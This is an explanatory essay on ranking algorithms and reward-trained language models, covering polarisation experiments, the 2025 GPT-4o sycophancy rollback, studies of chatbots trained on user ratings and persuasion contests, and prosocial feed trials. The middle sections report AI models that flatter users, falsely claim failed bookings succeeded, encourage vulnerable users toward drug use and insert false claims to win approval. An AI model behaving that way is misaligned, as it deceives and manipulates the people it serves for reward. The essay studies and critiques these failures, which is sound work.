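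That doesn't make the large effect likely. An earlier study by Boxell and colleagues (2017) found that from 1996 to 2012 American polarisation grew fastest among the groups least likely to use the internet. The data end before Twitter introduced its algorithm in 2016, so they are limited evidence about the years when ranked feeds were everywhere. But they show that polarisation can grow quickly among people who spend little time online.

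Randomising individuals also misses effects that spread from one person to another. Participants in the Meta trial who got a chronological feed still had friends and relatives who used the algorithmic one, as did their politicians and the journalists they read. If the algorithm makes those people angrier, it affects the participants too, whichever feed they got.

Suppose ranked feeds raise everyone's hostility by 10 points, 2 from a person's own feed and 8 from what they hear from other people. Switching one person's feed would lower that person's hostility by at most 2 points. A trial of scattered individuals would therefore measure an effect of at most 2 points instead of 10, and recruiting more participants would make that estimate more precise without correcting it. Ranking can also change what people post, and the trial would miss this effect because those posts reach the treatment and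 control groups alike.

The 8 points are invented, and the real figure could be close to zero. To measure it, researchers would have to change the feed for whole communities at once and compare them with communities that kept the old one. The communities would need to have little contact with each other, and the trial would probably have to last for years. Browser extensions can't do this, because they reach only the people who install them. A platform could, since it can change the ranking for a whole town or country, but it would have to let outsiders see any other changes it made to the feed during the trial.

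## Language models trained to win approval, sales or votes

A feed only selects from posts that people have already written, whereas a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes new text. If false or flattering text scores well, training can make the model produce more of it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models. OpenAI starts with a model already trained on a large body of text, then trains it on examples of ideal answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt and OpenAI scores each one using several reward signals. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts, much as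 a platform sets its ranking weights.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. The main reward signal rates the quality of the answer, and a second adds the chance of a thumbs-up.

| Answer | Main reward | Chance of a thumbs-up | Total if a thumbs-up counts 0.5 | Total if a thumbs-up counts 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 0.8 | 50% | 1.05 | 1.3 |
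| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 80% | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Doubling the weight on thumbs-ups gives praise a higher total reward than candour, although the main reward is still higher for candour. Neither answer's total includes the savings that the user might lose. Training on this reward also changes how the model responds to everyone, whereas a feed's score affects the order of one person's posts.

### The GPT-4o update

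On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model available through ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with people too much. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

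The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down. In a shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It described the later, fuller explanation as an early assessment and gave no figures for how much the ratings contributed.

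Before the release, OpenAI tested the model's abilities and checked its safety, mostly against misuse by malicious users. It also ran an A/B test, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. But the test's measures included thumbs-up ratings, and a model trained to get thumbs-ups will tend to score well on them whether or not its answers help users.

None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but managers gave more weight to the favourable numbers. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

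The company then added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight in training. That last change should help with flattery that users come to regret, but it would do little about flattery they keep enjoying or about harm to other people.

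### Manipulating the users who reward it

Some months earlier, researchers had warned about training on user ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned it. After a few rounds of training, the chatbot claimed that bookings had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk users out of the trip instead, asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

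Another setting resembled therapy, with users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Williams and colleagues first had every user reward the chatbot for encouraging them, then reduced the share who did so to 2%. The chatbot learned to encourage that 2% while still giving the other users appropriate advice.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why this wins more approval. Suppose sound advice gets a thumbs-up from 70% of ordinary users but only 20% of vulnerable users, who make up 2% of the total, while encouragement gets one from 10% of ordinary users and 90% of vulnerable ones.

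| Strategy | Overall thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 69.0% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
| Encouragement only for the vulnerable 2% | 70.4% |

Targeting produces a higher overall rate, but by only 1.4 percentage points, so a company watching that rate would see only a slight improvement. Tests on typical conversations could also easily miss the targeting. In the experiment, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

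The obvious remedies worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed in ordinary safety training data, up to 75% of the total. This improved scores on the standard tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings, but learned to steer users away from booking instead.

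All of this happened in simulation, and the researchers admit that some of the settings were unrealistic. They argue that the problem would arise even if only a small minority of real users rewarded harmful replies. It seems plausible that enough users would reward flattery, but it is harder to say how many would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs.

The simulated recommenders that learned user tampering gained by changing people's opinions over time. The chatbot needed only one or two turns of conversation, because it could gain by identifying people who were already easy to please. Feedback from paid raters is somewhat safer in this respect than feedback from users, because a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer and so can't tailor the answer to that person's weaknesses.

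### Sales pitches, campaign speeches and news posts

Models can also be rewarded for winning customers, voters or readers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the effects of this competition by training two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on real product descriptions, biographies of political candidates and news articles. Each model wrote two messages about the same item, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 people with different backgrounds, chose between them.

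El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the messages the majority preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. A different model, GPT-4o, compared each message with its source and flagged problems such as false claims.

The table shows the results of text feedback, measured on items that weren't used in training. A model no better than its original version would win 50% of the choices.

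| Contest | Model | Wins against the original | Flagged messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation: 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation: 5.7% to 7.2%; populism: 26.7% to 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation: 5.1% to 6.4%; populism: 23.0% to 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation: 1.7% to 4.8%; encouraging harmful behaviour: 1.6% to 1.9% |
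| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation: 7.8% to 5.5%; encouraging harmful behaviour: 1.0% to 1.4% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, a material the product description didn't mention. In a post about a bombing, it raised the death toll from 78 to 80. Where the original model had called a candidate a "defender of our Constitution," the trained model described the candidate as fighting the "radical progressive left's assault" on it. The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful.

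This fits the theory that optimizing a proxy objective tends to damage what the objective omits. Llama was an exception. It got better at winning readers while its disinformation fell by more than a quarter, so winning them doesn't always require falsehood.

The abstract makes the trade-off look simpler than it is in the results, because it pairs figures from different training methods and models. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the method that gained 6.3 points raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. For elections, it pairs a 4.9-point gain by Llama with increases in disinformation (22.3%) and populism (12.5%) from Qwen, but the Qwen model that showed those increases gained 2.4 points. The social media figures, a gain of 7.5 points and 188.6% more disinformation, come from the same model and training method.

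The word "sales" also overstates what the experiment measured. The simulated customers chose between two pitches for the same product, so the results show which pitch they preferred but not whether they would buy more.

### How far to trust the simulated market

El and Zou tested one result on people. Participants compared 925 pairs of descriptions and preferred the trained Llama's version 56.2% of the time, close to the 55.9% in simulation. This is good evidence that the gain in persuasion was real, at least for sales pitches, but it doesn't show that the text persuaded people because it was less honest.

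The simulated audience couldn't try the product or check another news source, so the model was penalized for a false claim only if it sounded wrong. El and Zou accept that training on real people's feedback might reduce the problem, because real customers return goods and write bad reviews. But this would help less with political claims, which voters often can't check before they vote.

Automated judging is more of a problem when harms are rare. GPT-4o judged each set of messages three times. In two of those rounds, it flagged 2.54% of Llama's sales pitches both before and after training. The widely quoted 14.0% rise comes entirely from the other round, in which it flagged 1.76% before and 2.73% after, a difference of about ten of the 1,024 test pitches.

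People also checked 20 examples for each type of harm and mostly agreed with GPT-4o, though it missed four of ten cases of harmful encouragement. Twenty examples are too few to show how often GPT-4o wrongly flags an honest message. If it wrongly flagged 1% of honest messages, false alarms would make up a large part of a measured harm rate of 2%.

Averaging percentage increases exaggerates the effect further. El and Zou report an average rise of 71% in social media disinformation across models and methods. If we average the actual rates instead, disinformation rises from 4.7% to 5.2% of posts, an increase of 11%. The figures differ because Qwen started from a very low rate, so its relative increase was very large.

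The researchers repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and other demographic facts instead of life stories. The models again became more persuasive. Populism rose by an average of 19% and misrepresentation by an average of 18%, but election disinformation didn't change on average and harmful encouragement fell by 6%.

Populist rhetoric increased for both models, with both training methods and both audiences, which makes it the most reliable finding. It is also the least clearly harmful. El and Zou count it as a failure because it oversimplifies issues, undermines trust in institutions and sets groups against each other, but they acknowledge that it can express genuine public feeling. A voter who agrees that elites have betrayed the country may find the populist version of the speech more honest.

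El and Zou compared trained models with the originals, but some of the new errors might come from fine-tuning a small model on its own writing, regardless of who picked the examples. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages, as a control, would separate that effect from the audience's influence.

### How much current assistants flatter

Preference training may not be the only cause of sycophancy. Williams and colleagues thought it unclear how much sycophancy a model picks up from its original training text. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests models at successive stages of training and disputes in its title that preference data are at fault.

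Researchers measure several behaviours under the name "sycophancy". One test counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Another counts how often it agrees with the user's opinions, and a third counts replies that protect the user's self-image, for example by accepting a doubtful premise. A model could improve on one test and get worse on another.

Newer models are not consistently less sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.0 an average sycophancy score of 1.43, Gemini 2.5 a score of 1.83 and Gemini 3.0 a score of 1.48, which was not significantly different from Gemini 2.0's. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave users more reasons for their view than against it, with no significant trend since 2024.

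*FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and found that they were often sycophantic but rarely cold. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but also made most of them colder towards people who deserved support. Grok 4.6 was the least sycophantic without that instruction, but it failed 26.4% of the tests for coldness, compared with at most 5.5% for any other model. Training a model only to avoid flattery could therefore make it colder, because that objective omits kindness.

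The effects on users are less certain. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. The Decoder describes a case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The top-voted human reply on Reddit explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable". (Strangers on Reddit may be harsher than the friends people would otherwise ask, so part of the 49% gap could reflect the choice of humans.)

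The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. A single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it, and more convinced that they were in the right. Yet they rated the sycophantic replies more highly, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again.

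These are stated intentions, and nobody followed the participants to see whether they apologised. But the pattern would mislead a company that trains on ratings, because the ratings would include the user's approval but not the objections of a friend who never got an apology.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* provides some evidence the other way. It found that chatbots made more sycophantic than any of the ordinary models tested didn't push people's choices further apart. Both findings can be true, because flattery might make people surer of themselves in a quarrel without making their decisions more extreme.

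### Time spent and advertising

Advertising gives a company reason to pursue kinds of engagement other than ratings, such as long sessions and frequent visits. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* announced advertisements for some users, with the promise "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". The company said that advertisements would not influence answers, and it barred them from appearing near topics such as health and politics.

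Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, decided against advertising. Its *Claude is a space to think* argues that even advertisements kept separate from the answers would create an incentive to increase how long people spend with Claude and how often they return, whereas the most useful conversation may be a short one. The policy removes one motive for maximising use but not every motive, because Anthropic relies on subscriptions and business contracts, and a company that sells subscriptions also profits when customers feel they can't do without the product.

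OpenAI began its advertising trial on 9 February. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* reports that OpenAI later let advertisers pay by the click, which ties its income to what users do. By autumn, most campaigns paid by the click or aimed at results such as purchases, according to Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem*. The software that picks the advertisements is therefore a recommender system with a familiar kind of goal. OpenAI tells advertisers that it selects advertisements by "expected relevance and outcomes", using the current conversation among other signals.

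If OpenAI keeps that software fully separate from the model, nothing pushes the model towards answers that sell. A promise about time spent is harder to check, because a company can pursue a goal without including it in the model's reward. In its 2025 account, OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the A/B test results it examines. If heavier use counts in favour of a new version, the company will tend to release models that people use more, even if it never trains a model to prolong conversations.

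Digiday's *Why OpenAI’s ad business is still a work in progress* cites an estimate that ChatGPT users' average daily time fell from 25.2 minutes in early March 2026 to 20.6 in mid-May. The fall doesn't show whether OpenAI was trying to increase time spent. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* calls for independent audits and for strict separation between the staff who optimise advertising and those who train the model. An audit would need to cover launch decisions as well as reward signals.

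### Written rules and the ability to refuse

Assistants share the central weakness of feeds, which is that a company can log a rating or a click at once but may never learn about a lost friendship or a foolish investment. However, a developer can tell an assistant in plain language what to avoid, while an engagement formula can't count a harm until someone gives it a number. OpenAI's rules for its models, the Model Spec, discourage sycophancy, and Anthropic trains Claude with a written constitution.

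An assistant can also refuse a request or give an unwelcome answer, while a feed always has to show something next. Because the conversation is recorded, another model can check whether the assistant followed its rules. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, such checks caught open encouragement of drug use fairly well but often missed subtler attempts to discourage a booking.

Training a model on a reward can override the rules it was given, however. The model in those experiments had safety training before it began encouraging drug use, and El and Zou's models had instructions to tell the truth. In April 2025 OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy, but no launch test to check whether GPT-4o followed it.

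## Adding safety and social outcomes to the ranking

The direct remedy for an omission is to measure the missing factor and put it in the score. For safety, the simplest version is

score = predicted engagement − penalty × predicted chance of harm

A classifier, software trained to recognise a kind of text, estimates the chance that a post will do harm. The ranking multiplies that chance by a penalty and subtracts the result from the post's predicted engagement. With a penalty of 10, a post that is certain to do harm loses 10 points. X's negative weights lower a post's score in a similar way, but they depend on whether the viewer is likely to object. A classifier can also count harm to the person a post attacks, even if every viewer enjoys the post.

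Suppose a feed has four posts to rank, with invented numbers.

| Post | Predicted engagement | Predicted chance of harm | Score with penalty 2 | Score with penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults aimed at a named woman | 10 | 80% | 8.4 | 2.0 |
| The woman quoting those insults | 9 | 60% | 7.8 | 3.0 |
| Local news | 7 | 5% | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Holiday photo | 6 | 0% | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The woman's post is harmless, but it repeats the insults, so the classifier gives it a high chance of harm. With a penalty of 2, the abusive post stays on top. A penalty of 10 moves it to the bottom but also moves the woman's post below the holiday photo. No penalty value gives the right order, because her post rises above the abusive one only when the penalty exceeds 5, and by then it is already below both the news and the photo. Fixing the order would require a better classifier.

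This mistake is realistic. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* cites research in which members of minority groups recounted racist language used against them, and platforms treated their posts as hate speech.

### What a harm classifier measures

Google's Jigsaw unit runs Perspective, a widely used set of classifiers for online comments. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental version, for which Jigsaw trained a language model on human ratings of about 12,000 comments from Reddit, Wikipedia, the New York Times and other sites. The model scores a comment for traits such as insult, fearmongering, compassion and curiosity.

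Stray and colleagues combined these traits into a ranking:

score = constructive traits − ½ × manipulative traits − ½ × toxic traits

Each term in the formula is an average. The constructive traits are reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. A post that scores 0.6 on all of them and zero on every other trait gets 0.6. If it also scores 0.8 for manipulation and 0.4 for toxicity, it gets 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0. Engagement still matters, even though the formula has no term for it, because the formula only reorders the first 50 or so posts the platform has already picked.

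On test data, Perspective's classifier for identity attacks scored a real attack above an innocent comment in 97% of pairs. But even an accurate classifier can flag mostly harmless posts when attacks are rare, as they are in most feeds. Suppose 1 post in 100 is an attack, and a classifier flags 90% of attacks and 5% of everything else. Among 1,000 posts, it flags 9 attacks and about 50 harmless posts. A flagged post then has only a 15% chance of being an attack, so if a feed treats every flag as certain, most of the posts it demotes will be harmless.

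Stray and colleagues dropped several of Perspective's classifiers that turned out to measure the wrong thing from their ranking. The nuance classifier mostly responded to comment length, so ranking by it would have rewarded people for writing longer comments. The classifiers for profanity, sexual content and flirtation flagged too many constructive posts.

### Surveys and other signals beyond engagement

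A platform can ask a sample of users whether a post was worth their time, train a model on the answers, and add its predictions for all other users to the ranking score. The main difficulty is getting enough answers. Over six months, the software in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge recorded 84 million likes, shares and other actions. The researchers also put a survey question in participants' feeds about once a week and analyzed 10,832 answers, or one for about every 7,800 recorded actions.

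Users' sincere answers about what they want can also leave out social outcomes. In the Twitter audit by Milli and her co-authors, ranking by those answers still showed users attacks on the other political side.

Ratings of news sources come from outside the platform and don't depend on users. One ranking in the Challenge added posts from 95 outlets that two rating companies, NewsGuard and Ad Fontes, both considered reliable. A rating for a whole outlet is easy to apply, but it can't be used to identify a false story from a reliable newspaper, and it doesn't cover posts by ordinary people.

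### Choosing the weights

Platform employees usually choose the weights using tests, surveys and their own judgement. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) works out what the weights should be in a simple model where two creators compete for one user's attention.

They describe a signal by its faithfulness, its noise and how hard it is to game. Faithfulness is how much more strongly the signal responds to the item the user values more. Noise is the variance of the prediction, which tends to be higher for behaviour with little data. If creators don't try to game the ranking, the best weights for the user follow a simple rule:

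weight ∝ faithfulness ÷ variance

An example with invented numbers shows how a faithful signal can deserve a low weight.

| Signal | Faithfulness | Variance | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Survey answer | 0.4 | 0.08 | 5 |

The average difference between the two items is four times as large in survey answers as in clicks, but the variance is eight times as large, so the survey answer gets half the weight. It still contributes more to the average difference in score between the items (5 × 0.4 = 2, compared with 10 × 0.1 = 1 for the click). In this model, a feed using only clicks puts the better item first 76% of the time, compared with 84% using only survey answers and 89% using the best mixture of the two. If the platform collected enough survey answers to cut their variance to 0.02, their weight should rise from 5 to 20.

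Companies have moved in both directions along this trade-off. Milli and colleagues report that YouTube shifted from views towards likes and dislikes to discourage clickbait titles, while Netflix came to rely more on what people watched than on their ratings because it had far more viewing data than ratings.

In the model, creators put more effort into gaming a signal if it has more weight and is easier to fake. But both creators game it equally, so their efforts cancel out and the user sees the same order as without gaming. Gaming therefore doesn't affect which weights are best for users, while creators are better off when the weights favour signals that are hard to fake, because they waste less effort.

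This result assumes that a creator's tricks don't change how much an item is worth to the user, and that every creator is willing to use them. Both assumptions often fail. The Polish party that moved to 80% negative posts also changed what its followers read, and a publisher that refuses to write clickbait loses its place to one that writes it. A platform that cares about its users should probably give extra weight to signals that are hard to game, even if the theorem implies otherwise.

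Milli and colleagues also applied their method to data on roughly 70 million web links shared on Facebook. Weights that accounted for noise gave users more value than weights that ignored it. The noise-adjusted weights also reduced misinformation and raised the quality of the sites, although the method wasn't designed to do either. Measuring what users value more accurately can sometimes improve an omitted factor by accident, but it isn't a reliable way to do so.

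### Approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that win approval from people who usually disagree. Its supporters want to change what earns attention. *Bridging Systems* describes a hypothetical platform where clever takedowns of opponents no longer bring status.

One way to compute a bridging score is to predict how much each side will value a post and keep the lower number. Suppose Democrats would rate post A 5 out of 5 and Republicans would rate it 2, while both would rate post B 3. Post A has the higher average, 3.5 compared with 3, but bridging ranks post B first because its lower rating is 3 and post A's is 2.

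Community Notes on X is the best-known system in use that works on this principle. Volunteers write notes to correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. The service began as Birdwatch, and Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain that it uses matrix factorisation to find notes that appeal across different groups. This method infers people's leanings from the pattern of their ratings. In simplified form,

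predicted rating = note's broad appeal + rater's leaning × note's leaning

Suppose four-fifths of the raters have a leaning of +1 and the rest have −1. Note A has broad appeal of 0.1 and a leaning of 0.8. The majority rates it 0.9 and the minority −0.7, for an average of 0.58. Note B has broad appeal of 0.5 and a leaning of 0.1. The majority rates it 0.6 and the minority 0.4, for an average of 0.56. Note A would rank first by average rating, but note B ranks first by broad appeal, so a large group can't win just by outnumbering the other side.

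Community Notes uses bridging to select notes, so its record is weak evidence about using bridging to order a feed, where posts on every subject compete for the same space. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues used the data on Facebook links to show that a naive version of bridging can raise the quality of the top-ranked sites but push down links about controversial topics. This can happen because both sides may give a cake recipe 4 out of 5, while even the fairest article about abortion gets a 3 from one of them. A feed could avoid this by comparing articles about abortion only with each other.

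A feed that increases agreement can also make people's beliefs less accurate. Suppose two people estimate the chance of an event that will happen at 90% and 50%, for an average of 70%. If a feed moves them both to 60%, they agree, but their average is further from the truth. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024) make this objection in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, using the example of forecasting sea levels. On questions with a right answer, they would rather have people who disagree but whose average is accurate.

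Ovadya nevertheless argues that bridging should be the default on social media. In his view, engagement ranking is divisive, and a chronological feed rewards whoever posts most. He doesn't claim that bridging is enough by itself.

### Scores for users' own values

A feed can also score posts by the values they express. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, a language model labels each post for the 19 basic values on Schwartz's list, and the user gives values positive weights to promote them or negative weights to reduce them. The system multiplies each value's strength in the post by the user's weight for it, then adds the results to get the post's score. Someone who gives caring a weight of 1 and dominance a weight of −1 would see a post about volunteering rise and a boastful one fall.

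In two experiments with 141 and 250 participants, each person compared their original Twitter feed with a version ranked by their values, without knowing which was which. People could tell the two apart, but this got harder as the ranking included more values. A post that fits six weights reasonably well may not express any one value strongly, so a user who adjusts every control may get a feed that reflects their choices without noticing that it does.

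This method gives users more control but protects only what they care about. A user who values dominance will get more of it, and the people being dominated have no say in the weights.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest test of such rankings took place around the 2024 American presidential election. Stray and colleagues recruited users of Facebook, X and Reddit through market research companies. More than 250,000 people started the screening survey, but only 9,386 made it into the final sample. About 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

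Participants installed a browser extension that changed their feeds on all three platforms between September 2024 and February 2025. The researchers randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of five rankings. Three of the rankings had won a contest judged by academics, and the research team chose the other two, both based on Perspective. (Jigsaw, which makes Perspective, partly funded those two.)

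- *Uprank Bridging* moved constructive posts and comments up.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* used the formula above, which also moves manipulative and toxic ones down.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that defy expectations, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both parties to find valuable.
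- *Add News* inserted posts from the 95 reliable outlets, up to 15% of the feed.

The main measure of affective polarisation combined the feeling thermometer with a question about how comfortable people were having friends in each party. Across all five rankings, it fell by 0.027 standard deviations compared with the control group. The fall is significant at the 5% level, with a confidence interval from almost zero to about 0.05.

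The thermometer gap between the parties, which averaged about 40 points, fell by 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues compare this to two and a half years of the national increase, but on its own, the thermometer result is significant only at the 10% level. Participants who hadn't used X before the study showed a smaller, non-significant fall of 0.015 standard deviations.

The table gives the results for each ranking. Polarisation and experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes per day. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

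| Ranking | Affective polarisation | Users' experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
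| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |

All five rankings lowered polarisation slightly, but only two of the reductions were significant, and the differences between the rankings are too small to show that one is better than another. *Diverse Approval*, the ranking closest to bridging as its supporters define it, had the smallest estimated effect. It relied on a language model's predictions of what Republicans and Democrats would like, and nobody had systematically checked those predictions. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a ranking based on the two sides' actual approval would perform.

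In the paper's headline figures, time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. These match the paper's figures for the two Perspective rankings alone, so they may not describe all five rankings. A simple average of the five gives a fall of 0.29 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit, and a rise of 0.13 on X.

The experiment found no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge (even with *Add News*), empathy for the other party, support for political violence or beliefs about the other party's support for it. Users' overall experience got slightly worse, mainly because of *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*. General trust in other people rose slightly.

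With ten main outcomes, a single result at the 5% level deserves some caution. If the outcomes were unrelated and the rankings did nothing, there would be a 40% chance of at least one such result. But the result is in the same direction as in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, where moving hostile posts down made people warmer towards the other party. Together, the two experiments make a small real effect fairly likely.

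Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* argues that a platform would get a larger effect than the extension did, because the extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Users who became less hostile might also share less hostile posts, and creators might write differently to suit the new ranking. This is plausible, but creators could just as well learn to fool the classifiers. Some of the researchers are building open-source feeds for Bluesky and related services, which should give a better idea of how creators respond.

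### A Bluesky trial and a test of beliefs

Bluesky lets outsiders build their own feeds, so researchers can test ranking algorithms there without a browser extension or a company's permission. William Brady and colleagues did this in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Nature, 2026). They gave 2,000 American partisans one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by engagement, one was chronological, and one, called "diversified extremity", gave less weight to politically extreme users.

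According to a summary of the study on Fabio Giglietto's website, the engagement feed contained 13% to 17% more toxic content than the chronological one. It also contained more material that was moral, emotional or about conflict between groups, by 5% before the election and 23% after it. The diversified feed contained 6% to 7% less of this material than the engagement feed.

After the election, users with the engagement feed enjoyed Bluesky less, while those with the diversified feed enjoyed it as much as before or more. Northwestern University (2026) also reports that people had a positive experience with both alternatives. These results fit the view that engagement ranking can make a service less pleasant, although enjoyment reported in a survey is different from time spent.

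The diversified feed gave users a more accurate idea of how their peers think people should talk about politics, but it didn't significantly reduce hostility between the parties. Neither algorithm significantly changed how much users engaged with toxic posts. The top 5% of participants accounted for 75% of that engagement, so the behaviour of a few people can strongly influence what an engagement ranking learns.

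Burton and colleagues tested how different rankings affect beliefs. First, 500 Americans voted on 72 short arguments about six topics, including gender-neutral bathrooms and whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. Then 1,000 other people gave their opinions on the same topics, read three arguments on each, and gave their opinions again.

Each ranking chose three arguments to show people. The bridging feed chose those whose upvotes were split most evenly between liberals and conservatives. An "intelligence-based" feed showed people arguments that the other side liked and their own side tended to skip, in the hope of showing them inconvenient truths. Other participants saw a random selection, the arguments with the most votes of any kind, or the favourites of their own political side.

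*Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2026) reports that feeds ranking content by its popularity with the user's own side left people with more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any other ranking. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* adds that people rated those feeds as more insightful. A survey asking users how insightful their feed was would therefore have given a higher score to the ranking that produced the least accurate beliefs.

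Bridging and intelligence-based ranking had only partial success. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) notes that the effects varied widely between topics and that neither approach was always best. Each person saw three arguments per topic and answered again immediately, so the experiment measured first reactions. The researchers also calculated polarisation and accuracy for 10,000 random groups of 100 people in each condition. Because each condition had only about 200 people, those groups overlap heavily, and their large number adds no evidence about how other people would react.

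### Does a safer ranking cost engagement?

The Challenge and the earlier experiment that hid toxic posts found similar effects on time spent on Facebook but different effects on X. On Facebook, hiding toxic posts cut active time by 9%, and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* cut it by about 7% (0.37 minutes from an average of 5.6). On X, hiding toxic posts had no significant effect on time spent, while the Challenge's ranking increased it by about 16%.

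The earlier extension removed toxic posts and comments completely, while the Challenge's ranking removed nothing, so anyone who scrolled far enough could still find the abuse. The ranking also moved constructive posts up, which may have held some people's attention. Users still saw what their friends were angry about, which could also explain why the Challenge found no effect on well-being, whereas hiding toxic posts made people lonelier in a later trial.

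The Challenge measured time with the earlier study's method, so the measure doesn't explain the difference in results. But the Challenge reported fewer kinds of engagement. A software fault spoiled its early count of posts viewed on Facebook, and its paper gives no figures for advertisements loaded. In the earlier study, advertisements loaded on Facebook fell by 27% when toxic posts were removed, and platforms still have no other estimate of what a safer feed would cost in revenue.

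The studies also differed in their samples and timing. The earlier study was small and short, and recruited most of its participants through Twitter advertisements in 2022. The Challenge followed a much larger and more varied group for six months in 2024, after Twitter had become X under a new owner and changed much of its ranking. X may have ranked posts badly that year, even for its own purposes. One mistake could have been its heavy weight on replies, which a former manager later blamed for ragebait.

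Stray and colleagues say that they don't know why X differed. They conclude that at least some platforms could make their feeds better for society without hurting business. That seems right, and it resembles the four-factor feed with part of its budget unused. But adding safety to the ranking can still reduce the time people spend on a platform. *Diverse Approval* cut time on X by a sixth, and most of the other rankings reduced time on Facebook.

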